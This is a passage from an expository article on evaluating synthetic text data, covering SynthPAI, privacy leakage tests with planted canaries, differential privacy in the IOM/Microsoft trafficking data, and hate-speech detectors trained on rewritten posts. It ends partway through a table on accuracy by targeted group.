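Personas are another source of variety. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, used them to build SynthPAI, a collection of 7,823 Reddit-style comments for testing how well language models can infer personal attributes, such as age or income, from what someone writes. Researchers had studied this with real comments but had not published them, because the comments and their labels would have exposed their writers.

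The team first had GPT-4 invent 300 people, each with eight attributes and a suitable writing style. A language model then played each person in simulated discussion threads. It picked threads likely to interest that person, read the earlier comments and wrote replies. Because language models tend to agree with one another, the instructions allowed some characters to disagree. They also told the model to hint at a person's background without stating it, so a comment might mention something that only a resident of one city would know, but not name the city.

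### Realism, labels and coverage

One way to check stand-ins is to mix them with real records and see whether people can tell them apart. Yukhymenko and colleagues had 40 people judge 500 SynthPAI comments and 500 real Reddit comments, with two people judging each comment. The judges were right 51.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They answered "real" for 83% of the real comments and 79% of the synthetic ones. They had little evidence to judge by, since half of the comments in SynthPAI are no longer than 69 characters.

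A program may find differences that people miss, so developers can train a classifier to separate real records from stand-ins and see whether it does better than guessing. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that SynthPAI's users have posted less than real Reddit users and write much shorter posts. A program that compared whole posting histories could probably use these differences to tell the two groups apart. But a stand-in that both people and classifiers mistake for a real record may still have the wrong label, so neither test shows whether it is useful.

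Label preservation means that the source's label is still correct for the stand-in. To check this, someone has to read the stand-ins and label them again, ideally without seeing the intended labels. For SynthPAI, GPT-4 marked each comment that revealed an attribute, and a person then reviewed all the comments. The reviewer accepted 4,072 of GPT-4's 4,748 marks and added 658 that it had missed. Yukhymenko and colleagues report a false positive rate of only 1%, but that is the 676 rejected marks as a share of more than 57,000 cases in which there was nothing to mark. The rejected marks were 14% of all the marks GPT-4 made, and they would have stayed in the dataset without human review.

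A stand-in can also keep its label for the wrong reason. The freely generated message in the table is recognisable as financial abuse only because its writer says so, whereas a reader of Marta's message has to infer the abuse from the card, the allowance and the choir. Relabelling would not reveal this difference, because both messages get the same label.

Coverage is how much of the variety in the real records the stand-ins include. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) measures it as one of a set of checks. Each record is turned into an embedding, so that similar records lie close together. A real record counts as covered if some synthetic record is closer to it than its k-th nearest real neighbour is, where the tester chooses k. The score is the share of real records covered.

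This method is least strict for rare cases. A message about an unusual form of abuse has no close neighbours among the real records, so a synthetic message can be very different from it and still count as covering it. Rare cases also hardly affect the total, so developers who care about a particular kind of case need to count it separately.

Similar averages can hide large differences too. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, generated 240 conversations between a simulated user and a chatbot and compared them with transcripts of real counselling. They used a model to count how many of 21 personal attributes each conversation revealed. The average was 9.03 for the synthetic conversations and 9.11 for the real ones, yet 17 of the 21 attributes appeared at significantly different rates.

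| Attribute revealed | Synthetic conversations | Real counselling |
|---|---|---|
| How depressed the person is | 85.8% | 27.4% |
| Mental health conditions | 97.5% | 57.5% |
| Age | 47.1% | 87.7% |
| Sex | 25.4% | 85.8% |
| Pregnancy status | 0% | 28.3% |

The researchers think the instruction to play a distressed person made the model dwell on symptoms and leave out the incidental details that real people mention. The setting may also explain some of the difference, since the real clients were talking to a counsellor and the simulated ones to a chatbot. A privacy test using these conversations would probably overstate how often people reveal their depression and understate how often they reveal their age.

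### Comparing scores and rankings

Developers can also put stand-ins to use and measure the results. For training data, they train one detector on real records and another on stand-ins, then test both on the same real records:

Score gap = score after training on real records − score after training on stand-ins

If the two detectors score 0.80 and 0.74, the gap is 0.06. Lin and colleagues reported the same kind of comparison as a ratio for their artificial case notes. A fair comparison of quality needs equal-sized training sets and several runs.

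The gap fails to detect the same problems as the score it is based on. Calculating it also requires real, labelled test records, and developers often use stand-ins because they have no such records. Apartsin and Aperstein found that most studies of synthetic medical conversations test models only on other synthetic conversations, so those studies can't measure the gap.

Synthetic test sets need a different comparison, because the stand-ins now do the measuring. Developers run several systems on both a real test and a synthetic one. If system 1 scores r₁ on the real test and s₁ on the synthetic test, and so on for n systems, the average difference is:

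Average score difference = (|r₁ − s₁| + |r₂ − s₂| + … + |rₙ − sₙ|) / n

A test that is too easy for everyone may still put the systems in the right order. Spearman's rank correlation, usually written ρ, measures this. It uses d, the difference between a system's rank on the real test and its rank on the synthetic one. When no two systems tie, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n × (n² − 1))

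It equals 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented example with four detectors:

| Detector | Real test | Synthetic test | Real rank | Synthetic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 0.76 | 0.93 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 0.71 | 0.94 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 0.65 | 0.90 | 4 | 4 |

The average score difference is 0.20, and ρ is 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. A charity that wanted the best of the four detectors could rely on the synthetic test, which correctly ranks W first. But if the charity required a score of at least 0.90 before deploying a detector, all four would pass the synthetic test even though none is good enough.

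Rankings of a few systems are also weak evidence. Three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated tests would agree completely one time in six. If the systems differ greatly in ability, even a poor test will usually rank them correctly.

### Why one metric is not enough

Wang, Maddi and colleagues designed SynAE for tests of AI agents that use software tools, such as a search function. Its validity measures check whether the actions and answers in a synthetic record fulfil the user's request, which is close to checking label preservation. Its fidelity measures check how closely the synthetic data resembles the real data, including whether agents get similar scores and rankings on both. Its diversity measures check how much the synthetic records differ from one another. SynAE does not measure privacy.

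One of their experiments resembles rewriting. They took 225 conversations about tourist attractions, randomly masked between 10% and 90% of the words in the users' requests, and had a language model fill the gaps. As masking increased, the share of synthetic requests that lay close to a real one fell from nearly all to almost none. Diversity rose, because the new words introduced new subjects. Anyone using only one of these measures would therefore choose an extreme, either the lightest masking for resemblance or the heaviest for diversity.

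Even the fidelity measures gave different results. Under heavier masking, the order in which agents should use their tools matched the real pattern less closely, but the ranking of the agents stayed largely the same. The stable ranking is limited evidence of fidelity because the researchers ranked only three agents, built on models of very different sizes. The largest model had also produced the reference answers for the masked versions, which could have helped its agent stay in first place.

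In another experiment, they filled part of the dataset with copies of a single conversation. Each copy was a real request, so the synthetic requests still resembled real ones almost perfectly. But the copies replaced other conversations, so diversity and coverage of the real answers fell. A check that looks at stand-ins one at a time can't detect this repetition.

Their last example shows how changing keywords can make a conversation inconsistent. They removed most of the conversations about certain kinds of attraction, then changed keywords in the rest to try to restore variety. A request for "art attractions" in Canada became one for "sporting attractions", but the assistant might still offer museums or concerts.

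| Dataset | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data with some kinds of attraction mostly removed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Keywords changed | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| New conversations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| New conversations from GPT-4o mini, a more capable model | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The keyword version has the highest fidelity of the three repairs and the lowest validity. Something similar could happen in an abuse dataset if software changed "brother" to "landlord" throughout Marta's message. Most of the text would stay the same, but it would now describe a landlord keeping a tenant's bank card, which is a much stranger situation. Each number in the table is an average of several measures. Wang, Maddi and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may not be the best way to combine them, since the measures may use different scales.

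### Whether SynthPAI leads to the same conclusions

Yukhymenko and colleagues checked their synthetic dataset, SynthPAI, more broadly than a single score would. Staab and others had tested how well language models infer personal attributes from real Reddit comments, and Yukhymenko's team repeated the main experiments from that study on SynthPAI and compared the findings. They gave 18 models all the comments by each invented person and asked the models to infer that person's attributes.

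Accuracy on SynthPAI was about 10% lower overall than on the real comments, but the models ranked in the same order. GPT-4 came first on both datasets, with 76% on SynthPAI, and larger models did better within each family. Agreement across 18 models is much stronger evidence than agreement across three. GPT-4 may have had some advantage on SynthPAI because it proposed most of the labels, so the dataset is skewed towards clues that GPT-4 can notice. But GPT-4 also came first on the real comments, which suggests that this advantage doesn't explain the ranking.

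The results for individual attributes varied more. GPT-4 inferred people's location with 80.0% accuracy on SynthPAI and 80.2% on the real comments. For relationship status the figures were 79.2% and 91.5%, and for age 69.4% and 78.3%. The team mainly attributes this to real people sometimes stating their age, location and income outright in a post. The team left such statements out of SynthPAI because they make the inference trivial. For clues of similar difficulty, accuracy followed much the same pattern in both datasets.

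The team also repeated a test of anonymisation. They ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that removes personal details, then gave the results to GPT-4. GPT-4 still inferred location about half the time, although the tool should have removed every mention of it. The team concluded, as Staab and colleagues had with real comments, that removing explicit details often fails to prevent inference.

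SynthPAI therefore seems suitable for comparing models, and probably for comparing anonymisation tools, although the team tried only one. It's a poor guide to how much a model could learn about the average Reddit user. The true amount is probably higher, because real users write more and sometimes state personal details outright. SynthPAI would also understate the value of an anonymisation tool that is good at deleting plain statements such as "I'm 34 and divorced", because the dataset contains so few of them.

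## What synthetic data can leak, and what preventing it costs

Developers who want synthetic records to resemble real ones often train the model on real records or include some as examples in its prompt. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, calls it a "common and dangerous misconception" that the resulting records are private simply because they are synthetic.

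### How real records influence synthetic text

If a developer puts Marta's message in the prompt as an example, the model may copy the £20 allowance or the choir into its output. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new texts, has a less direct effect. It makes the model more likely to produce the wording of those texts. In the worst case, the model repeats a whole passage. More often, Marta's message makes certain words slightly more likely across thousands of synthetic messages, none of which looks like hers.

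Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a given record was in the data used to train a model or generate a synthetic dataset. The attacker already has the record, or can guess its wording, and learns only whether it was included. This hardly matters for a film review, but if the records are messages to a domestic abuse service, an abuser could learn that his partner asked for help. Researchers also use the attack as a general test of privacy, because data that resists it will also resist attacks that try to reconstruct whole records.

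The attack is easiest for someone who can query the model and see the probability it assigns to a particular text. Publishers of safety datasets can keep the model private and release only the synthetic text, so what an attacker can learn from that text matters more.

### Testing for leaks with planted records

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, fine-tuned the open language model Mistral-7B on 43,296 excerpts from film reviews and, separately, on 120,000 news articles. The model then wrote a synthetic dataset as large as the original, from prompts requesting, for example, a sentence with positive sentiment or an article about sport. The researchers had prepared 1,000 test records, known as canaries, and planted about half of them in the training data, with 12 copies of each. They then tried to identify the planted canaries from the synthetic text.

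Their best attack counts pairs of neighbouring words:

1. The attacker counts how often each word follows each other word in the synthetic dataset.
2. From these counts, the attacker calculates how probable the canary's wording is.
3. The attacker trains four more models, two with the canary and two without, has each write a synthetic dataset, and repeats the calculation on those.
4. The attacker divides the first result by the average of the other four.

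Membership score = canary's probability in the released dataset / its average probability in the four comparison datasets

A high score suggests the canary was in the training data. The comparison datasets are necessary because a plain sentence looks probable whether or not the model trained on it. A second attack looked for the 25 synthetic texts that shared the most words with the canary.

The table gives each attack's AUC, which is the chance that a planted canary scores higher than one left out. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

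| Canaries | Attacker can query the model | Word pairs in synthetic text | Most similar synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary film reviews | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.602 |
| Unusual text among film reviews | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.547 |
| Ordinary news articles | 0.993 | 0.676 | 0.590 |
| Unusual text among news articles | 0.996 | 0.654 | 0.552 |

Synthetic text leaks, but much less than the model does. When Meeus and colleagues set the word-pair attack to wrongly flag 1% of the canaries they had left out, it detected 10.4% of the planted film reviews and 5.0% of the planted news articles. At the film-review rate, an attacker who tested 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the dataset, would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag 99. The attack is a poor way to search for victims, but an abuser who already suspects a particular person may act on weak evidence.

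The experiment was designed as a worst case. The attacker knew the rest of the private dataset and how the researchers had trained the model, which few real attackers would know. The 12 copies also made the canaries easier to detect. A canary had to appear about 16 times in the private data to be as detectable from the synthetic text as a canary that appeared once or twice was from the model itself. A message that appears once would probably be much harder to detect than the table suggests. But someone who sends a crisis service nearly the same message every week may be in the data many times.

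Removing copied sentences would not have stopped the word-pair attack. In one film-review experiment, each canary had 50 words, or 49 pairs of adjacent words. On average, 29.6 of those pairs appeared in the synthetic data when the canary was in the training set, compared with 28.0 when it wasn't. Eight-word sequences from a canary almost never appeared. The attack also worked better when the attacker had more synthetic text to count, so releasing more text from the same model reveals more about the real records.

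The synthetic film reviews leaked information even though they were good training data. A sentiment classifier trained on a version of them without canaries correctly classified 91.5% of real reviews, compared with 92.3% for one trained on real reviews.

Leakage can vary widely between generators. In *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic*, Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of model that imitate records of internet traffic. The success of membership inference ranged from 0% to 88% across models and datasets. Low measured leakage from one synthetic dataset is therefore weak evidence that another will leak little.

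### Whether unusual records leak less

Meeus and colleagues also varied how unusual the canaries were, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is low for everyday sentences and very high for random strings of words. An attacker who could query the model detected the most unusual canaries most easily. For an attacker who had only the synthetic text, detection improved slightly at first as the canaries became more unusual, then got worse until it was no better than guessing.

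The likely reason is that a model can memorise a text without readily reproducing it. Nonsense text leaves a strong trace in the model, but a prompt for a positive film review rarely makes the model output it. The most detectable film-review canaries had 30 ordinary words followed by 20 stranger ones. Their AUC was 0.760, compared with 0.741 for entirely ordinary canaries and 0.673 for entirely strange ones. The news results were less regular, but the most detectable canaries again combined an ordinary opening with an unusual ending. Many messages to a support service may have that shape, since people often begin with a conventional greeting and then describe something specific.

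Synthetic data may protect an unusual message mainly because the synthetic dataset contains nothing like it. This is a poor trade-off for anyone training a detector, because the data would protect victims of a rare form of abuse by leaving out the evidence needed to recognise it.

However, the experiment supports this only for unusual wording. "My landlord keeps my passport" uses ordinary words, but it may describe something that happened to only one person in the dataset. Earlier studies that Meeus and colleagues cite found the opposite in synthetic tables, where unusual records leaked more. A publisher can't assume that rare cases are safe without testing them.

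### Differential privacy

A failed attack proves only that one attack failed. Differential privacy limits all possible attacks, including ones that nobody has invented yet, by limiting how much one person's data can change what is released. The formal condition is:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

- **M** is the whole process that turns the real records into the release, including its random choices.
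- **D and D′** are two versions of the real dataset that differ only in one person's data. One might include Marta and the other leave her out.
- **S** is any set of possible releases, such as all the synthetic datasets that would convince Tom that Marta had contacted the charity.
- **Pr** is the probability that the process produces a release in that set.
- **ε** (epsilon) controls how far the two probabilities may differ. The number e is about 2.718, so at ε = 0 the probabilities must be equal, and at ε = 1 one can be about 2.7 times the other.
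- **δ** (delta) is a small extra allowance. With δ = 0, the limit on the ratio has no exceptions.

The condition must hold for every set S and every such pair of datasets, whichever of the two comes first.

The formula limits membership inference. If a test wrongly flags 1% of people who are not in the dataset, then at ε = 1 and δ = 0 it can correctly flag at most 2.7% of those who are. The word-pair attack caught 10.4% of the planted film reviews at the same error rate. It could not have done so well against data with this guarantee, provided the guarantee treated all 12 copies as one person's data. At ε = 5, the same calculation gives 148%, which sets no limit because no test can flag more than 100%. Readers therefore learn little from the label "differentially private" unless the publisher also gives ε.

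The publisher must also say what counts as one person's data. If the guarantee covers a single message and Marta sent 12, the factor limiting what the release reveals about her is e^(12ε), or about 163,000 at ε = 1. Ponomareva and colleagues note that this choice is especially difficult for text. Marta's message is also about Tom, and their sister might have written to the charity about the same events. A guarantee for each sender would not fully protect someone several senders describe.

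### Why small groups lose most

The simplest way to achieve differential privacy is to add random noise to a count. Suppose a charity wants to publish how many of its clients fit some description. Adding or removing one client changes the count by at most 1, so the charity can add a random number from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, whatever the size of the group.

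| True count | Standard deviation of the noise, as a share of the count, at ε = 1 | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 471% |
| 300 | 0.47% | 4.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.05% | 0.47% |

A charity can't avoid this by adding less noise to small counts. The noise has to hide whether any one person is in the data, and in a group of three, one person is a third of the total.

Noise can also make a group appear where none exists. Suppose there are 100,000 combinations of attributes that no client has, and the charity publishes every noisy count above 5. At ε = 1, about 337 of these empty combinations would pass the threshold by chance, while a real group of three would have only a 6.8% chance of passing. Raising the threshold to 10 would leave about two false groups, but it would also reduce the real group's chance to 0.05%, and even a real group of ten would be left out half the time. This example understates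 the noise needed, because it assumes that each client belongs to only one combination. Clients normally belong to many, and protecting all of those counts together takes more noise.

### Private training and private generation

Ponomareva and colleagues describe three ways to produce synthetic text with this guarantee, and say that private fine-tuning gives the best quality when there are enough real records and computing power. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model in many small steps, each calculated from a batch of examples. The private version caps how much each example can contribute to a step, then adds noise to the total. The cap often reduces the influence of unusual messages most, because examples that the model predicts badly tend to have the largest effect on it.

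The other two methods leave the model unchanged. In private inference, developers put different real messages into separate prompts and combine the model's predictions for the next word, adding noise where necessary, so the output seldom includes a word that fits only one person's message. In private evolution, the model first writes candidate messages without using any real ones. Each real message then counts as a vote for the candidate most like it. The developers add noise to the vote totals, and the model writes variations on the winners. Several rounds bring the candidates closer to the real messages. Someone with a very unusual case has only one vote, which the noise can easily outweigh.

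A mathematical guarantee covers the method as designed, but software can depart from the design. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend running privacy attacks on the synthetic data before sharing it, even when the method is differentially private. It is just as important for a detector's developers to check how many of the rare cases remain, because a method can satisfy the guarantee and still remove all of them.

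### How the trafficking data treats rare combinations

The trafficking data published by IOM and Microsoft shows the size of this loss, although it contains attributes rather than messages. The older public version lost many records because it required every combination of age, gender and citizenship to appear in at least 11 records. That rule ignored the other columns, so many of the remaining records were still unique.

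Edge and colleagues, who designed the replacement, extended the rule to every column and called the result k-synthetic data. Every combination of attributes in a synthetic record must occur in at least k real records, and they used k = 10. The program builds a synthetic record by copying attributes one at a time from a real record, and stops when the next attribute would create a combination that fewer than ten people share. It then pools the leftover attributes and builds more records from them under the same rule.

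Suppose the real data includes 14 Ukrainian men aged 39 to 47 who were exploited in Russia, and a relative recruited three of them. The program could copy the age, sex, citizenship and country of exploitation of one of those three, but "recruited by a relative" would have to go into a different synthetic record. The total number of people recruited by relatives would stay about right, after rounding, but the synthetic data would no longer show that any of these men were among them.

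Edge and colleagues tried the method on the older public dataset and on an unpublished one from a member of the trafficking collaborative.

| | Older public dataset | Unpublished dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | About 55,000 | About 52,000 |
| Columns | 33 | 41 |
| Extra records created by splitting | 4% | 46% |
| Synthetic count above which more than 80% of the real count survived | 20 | 320 |

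No combination shared by fewer than ten people appeared in either synthetic dataset, so the privacy rule worked as intended. The price was much higher for the unpublished data, which had more columns and had not already lost its rarest records. Counts there became reliable only for groups of more than 320, or about 0.6% of the records. (Edge and colleagues give this as 6%, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

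Even these figures make the method look better than it is. Combinations are sorted by how often they appear in the synthetic data, so one that vanished completely doesn't lower the score. Many did vanish. In the older public dataset, 60% of combinations of five attributes and 80% of combinations of ten belonged to fewer than ten people. In the unpublished dataset, most combinations of just two attributes were that rare.

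The first public release, in 2021, represented more than 156,000 victims identified in 189 countries and territories. IOM said that its records used only common combinations, so nobody could link them to distinctive people or small groups. That is reasonable if "small" means fewer than ten, but a trafficker who had exploited 30 people along a route that nobody else used could still recognise the route in the data and infer that at least ten of them had come forward.

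### Adding differential privacy

Repeated releases create another risk, because someone who compares two versions may be able to infer who joined the dataset in between. With differential privacy, the privacy losses add up when the same person's data goes into several releases, but the publisher can calculate and limit the total.

IOM and Microsoft first used this method in December 2022, for a dataset linking more than 17,000 victims with their accounts of over 37,000 perpetrators. The method follows the three steps described in *A simple recipe for private synthetic data generation*: choose which combinations to count, add noise to the counts, and generate records that fit the noisy counts. The last step can't weaken the privacy guarantee because it doesn't use the real records again.

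The main danger was false combinations of attributes. Microsoft explains that existing methods protected people by hiding real combinations among invented ones, which could lead police to watch trafficking routes that no victim had reported. Its software, Synthetic Data Showcase, lets the publisher raise the thresholds to reduce the number of invented combinations, but as in the charity example, this also removes more real ones. If a pair of attributes fails a threshold, the software also removes every longer combination that contains the pair.

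Detailed records also increase the noise. According to *Differentially private aggregation and synthesis*, part of Synthetic Data Showcase's documentation, the noise grows with the square root of the number of combinations that one record can contribute. A record with ten attributes contributes ten single attributes but 120 combinations of three, so at the same setting the noise on the three-way counts is about 3.5 times as large. To limit the noise, the software can cap the number of combinations per record and randomly drop any excess. The most detailed case files therefore lose the most combinations, and they may well describe the most complicated cases.

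The main dataset has used differential privacy since its 2024 update. The update covers more than 206,000 people from 190 countries and territories, according to IOM's *Counter Trafficking Data Collaborative (CTDC)*, a notice about the project's new website.

Ravn illustrates the accuracy of the 2025 data with people aged 39 to 47 whose trafficking lasted 13 to 24 months. The protected count for this group, meaning the real count after the privacy steps, is 795, but the synthetic dataset contains only 524 such records, or 34% fewer. The records must have gone missing in the last step, when the software assembled whole records from the counts, because the protected count already includes the privacy noise. This example shows that even a fairly large group can be badly represented, but one example can't show how common such errors are.

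IOM and Microsoft publish the protected counts beside the synthetic records for this reason. A technology analyst on the project told Ravn that the counts represent combinations of attributes better than the synthetic records do. Anyone reporting how many victims fit a description should therefore use the counts, though they cover only short combinations. If a developer trained a model on the synthetic records alone, the model would learn their errors, and the developer would have no warning of them.

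The row count is also misleading. The 2025 dataset has 257,969 rows, about 16% more than the number of survivors. Ravn attributes the extra rows to fabrication, but splitting records probably accounts for some of them. The original k-synthetic method also produced more records than people, without inventing any rare combinations.

### Ravn's critique and the makers' case

The makers' strongest argument is that the realistic alternative was to release less information, because the old method discarded so much. The new releases let researchers study how victims were recruited and controlled, in detail that IOM had previously withheld. Microsoft says it tried to limit false combinations instead of simply maximising privacy because inaccurate statistics could also harm victims by sending scarce help to the wrong places.

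Ravn accepts that the data allows new research but warns of "synthetic-washing", in which trust in the data's privacy hides questions about who controls it and who benefits. Microsoft developed both the software and the definition of privacy it relies on, although the company never had access to the sensitive records. That definition protects individuals, so it doesn't address Ravn's concern about policies aimed at survivors as a group. False combinations in the data make this problem worse if officials act on them.

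Neither side has much evidence about what happened after publication. One of the three project workers Ravn interviewed, a migration expert, said the data helps staff prepare proposals and talk to governments, but was not authorised to give specific examples. Ravn gives no case of a false combination misleading a policymaker. The analysis includes no interviews with survivors, so it can't establish what they would want.

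Two of the charities that supply records promise to remove a survivor's information on request. They can leave it out of the next release, but nobody can delete it from copies that people have already downloaded, and the synthetic data has no row belonging to that survivor that could be removed. Differential privacy makes this less dangerous, because the release would have been much the same without the survivor's information. For the same reason, survivors who withdraw can't tell from the new dataset whether the charity kept its promise.

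The same migration expert told Ravn that people in the most severe conditions are often the least able to seek help, so the original records probably include too few of them. If only a handful reach a caseworker, the privacy method may also suppress the combination of details that sets their cases apart. Someone studying the published data could then easily conclude that such cases don't occur.

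## Training abuse detectors on synthetic text

Most experiments that train detectors on synthetic replacements use abusive social media posts, because researchers already have large labelled collections of real ones for comparison. Detectors trained on rewritten posts score about as well as detectors trained on the originals. But when researchers read the rewritten posts, they found that many were no longer hateful or no longer mentioned the group under attack.

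### The rewriting experiment

Casula and colleagues set out in 2024 to replace two collections of English posts completely. One contained tweets about Black Lives Matter, Covid-19 and the 2020 US election, labelled offensive or not. The other was a sample of 3,013 posts from Measuring Hate Speech, a larger collection drawn from several platforms. They chose rewriting over free generation because developers train models to avoid writing abuse, and a model may be more willing to reword an insult than to invent one. The procedure had five steps:

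1. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, reworded each post, either as a plain paraphrase or in a more informal style. The informal version was meant to counteract the model's habit of using neutral language. Each post got at least nine candidate rewritings in each style.
2. The researchers discarded candidates that were almost identical to the original.
3. They trained a detector on the original posts and discarded every candidate that it labelled differently from the source post.
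4. They picked one surviving candidate at random for each post. A post with no survivors got no stand-in.
5. They trained new detectors on the stand-ins and tested them on real posts.

Of the rejected candidates, 95–98% failed the label check in step 3. Of the 2,161 training tweets, 1,444 ended up with a paraphrase and 1,557 with an informal version.

The table shows macro-F1, averaged over five training runs. HateCheck is a set of 3,727 test sentences designed to expose weaknesses in hate speech detectors.

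| Training data | Real tweets | Real Measuring Hate Speech posts | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 0.779 | 0.661 | 0.519 |
| Paraphrased tweets | 0.779 | 0.680 | 0.508 |
| Informal versions of tweets | 0.783 | 0.684 | 0.470 |
| Original Measuring Hate Speech posts | 0.540 | 0.791 | 0.338 |
| Paraphrased posts | 0.629 | 0.787 | 0.351 |
| Informal versions of posts | 0.606 | 0.793 | 0.359 |

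When the test posts came from the same collection as the training posts, detectors trained on rewritten posts and those trained on the originals differed only within the normal variation between runs. On the other collection, detectors trained on rewritten posts did better, and the clearest gain was from 0.540 to 0.629. Results on HateCheck were mixed, and detectors trained on rewritten tweets did worse than the one trained on the originals.

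Casula and colleagues think the gains came from removing words that a detector could use as a shortcut. In the original tweets, the five words most strongly associated with abuse were "CHEATER" and four swear words. After paraphrasing, they were "person", "individual", "idiot", "expressing" and one swear word. "CHEATER" was probably an insult from the 2020 election, and a detector that relied on it would do badly on posts about anything else.

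The label check makes the equal scores less surprising. It kept only rewritings that the old detector labelled as expected, so the new detector partly learned to imitate the old one and may make the same mistakes. If the old detector mistook an abusive rewriting for a harmless one, the check excluded that rewriting from the new detector's training set, even though such examples would have been the most useful for training it.

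The researchers also tested whether rewriting hid the source. An annotator searched by hand for the originals of 100 rewritten tweets in each style. Searching for a tweet's original text found 60–62% of the originals that were still online. Searching for the rewritten text found none. This is good evidence that a curious reader with a search engine would fail to find the source, but AI agents that now combine small clues about a person are much stronger attackers than one person searching by hand. Casula and colleagues also warn that rewriting doesn't guarantee that personal details are removed, and that the model could add private information from its training data.

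### What the rewritten posts had lost

The same research group then examined rewritten posts directly in *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2024). They paraphrased about 30,000 Measuring Hate Speech posts with Llama 2 and two Mistral models. Two annotators with experience of hate speech research judged whether a person or a model had written each of 500 texts, a mixture of real and rewritten posts. They also labelled 3,000 other rewritten posts for hate speech and for the groups mentioned.

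Almost half of the 3,000 posts changed label after rewriting, mostly from hateful to not hateful. The sample was half hateful by design, compared with 26% of the full collection, so a smaller share of labels would change in the full collection. But most of the hateful posts probably lost their hateful label, in some cases because the model refused to rewrite the post or described it instead. Llama 2 did this for 14% of posts and Mixtral, the larger Mistral model, for 5%.

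More often the model rewrote the post so politely that the hostility disappeared. One writer had told people to stop their "queer feminist" nonsense, in cruder words. The paraphrase began "kindly halt this conduct" and mentioned "unconventional gender identities". Phrases like these helped the annotators recognise 88% of the machine-written texts. A smaller number of posts became more hostile, often because the model missed sarcasm. One post mocked people who call it "barbaric" when brown people defend their homes, and the paraphrase dropped the sarcasm and called the defenders savage.

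Safety training is a likely cause of the softening, but it may not be the only one. The two Mistral models had no official safeguards, yet they softened posts only slightly less than Llama 2, which did. A developer therefore can't assume that a model without safeguards will preserve abuse.

Over a third of the rewritten posts no longer mentioned the group the original was about. References to gender, race and sexuality disappeared most often, and references to religion and disability less often. Among posts about several kinds of identity, such as race and gender, more than half mentioned at most one after rewriting. A detector trained on these texts would have few examples to learn from of abuse aimed specifically at Black women, for example.

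Slurs also disappeared from the lists of words most strongly associated with hate. In the original posts about disability, the top two words were forms of the same slur. In Mixtral's versions, the list included "individuals", "foolish", "intellectually" and "impaired", and the list for posts about sexuality began with "homosexual". Casula and colleagues worry that a detector could learn to treat words such as "woman" and "homosexual" as signs of hate, and so flag people who are describing themselves. Llama 2's lists included "offensive", "derogatory" and "respectful", which probably came from replies that criticised the post.

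### Why the scores hold up

Despite these losses, the detectors often scored well. This table gives macro-F1 for detectors trained on the original posts and on Mixtral's paraphrases, with and without the label check.

| Training data | Labelled hateful | Measuring Hate Speech posts | Tweets | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 26% | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| Paraphrases, no label check | 26% | 0.754 | 0.687 | 0.665 |
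| Paraphrases, label check | 3% | 0.802 | 0.525 | 0.364 |
| Originals plus paraphrases, no label check | 26% | 0.811 | 0.593 | 0.619 |

The label check removed nearly all the hateful examples. Across the three models, only 2–4% of the remaining texts were hateful. For Mixtral, roughly 670 hateful texts remained, compared with about 7,800 hateful posts in the source, yet macro-F1 on real posts from the same collection fell by only 0.009.

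One reason is that the detector is built on a language model already trained on a great deal of ordinary text, so a few hundred clear examples may be enough to teach it the most common kinds of hate. The surviving examples were also ones the old detector recognised, and test posts from the same collection mostly contain the same common kinds. The test score therefore barely falls when the detector misses the less common kinds.

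Without the label check, the training data contained thousands of polite texts still labelled hateful. This lowered the detector's score on the original collection but greatly raised it on the other two tests. Casula and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases contained more varied language, but the wrong labels may simply have made the detector quicker to flag posts. In the smaller rewriting experiment, the detector trained on original Measuring Hate Speech posts had an F1 of only 0.206 for the hateful sentences in HateCheck, which suggests that it missed most of them. A detector that flags more posts would do better on such a test even if it were no better at telling hateful posts from harmless ones. On a platform where well under 1% of posts are hateful, flagging more posts could produce a large number of false positives.

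None of these scores is broken down by group, so they could hide the kind of failure in the earlier invented example, where a detector missed all abuse of disabled people. Casula and colleagues argue that losing groups from the training data could make detectors less fair, but they did not measure this. The evidence that rewriting harms particular groups is therefore indirect, although losing so many of the relevant examples is a good reason to expect such harm.

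### Accuracy for each targeted group

A later study from the group, Casula and Tonelli's *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (2025), did measure accuracy by target. They added about 30,000 artificial posts to 1,000 real ones. This is a more favourable use of synthetic text than replacement, because the detector still trains on real abuse. They generated the artificial posts with several models, including Llama 3.1, and compared them with a much older technique that randomly swaps, inserts and deletes words or replaces them with synonyms.

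The table shows F1 for the hateful class, averaged over five runs. The Llama column is for the version given three real examples and an instruction to write about a particular group.

| Group targeted | Real posts only | With random word edits | With Llama 3.1 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.756 | 0.806 | 0.801 |
| Disability | 0.698 | 0.799 | 0.774 |
| Race | 0.696 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
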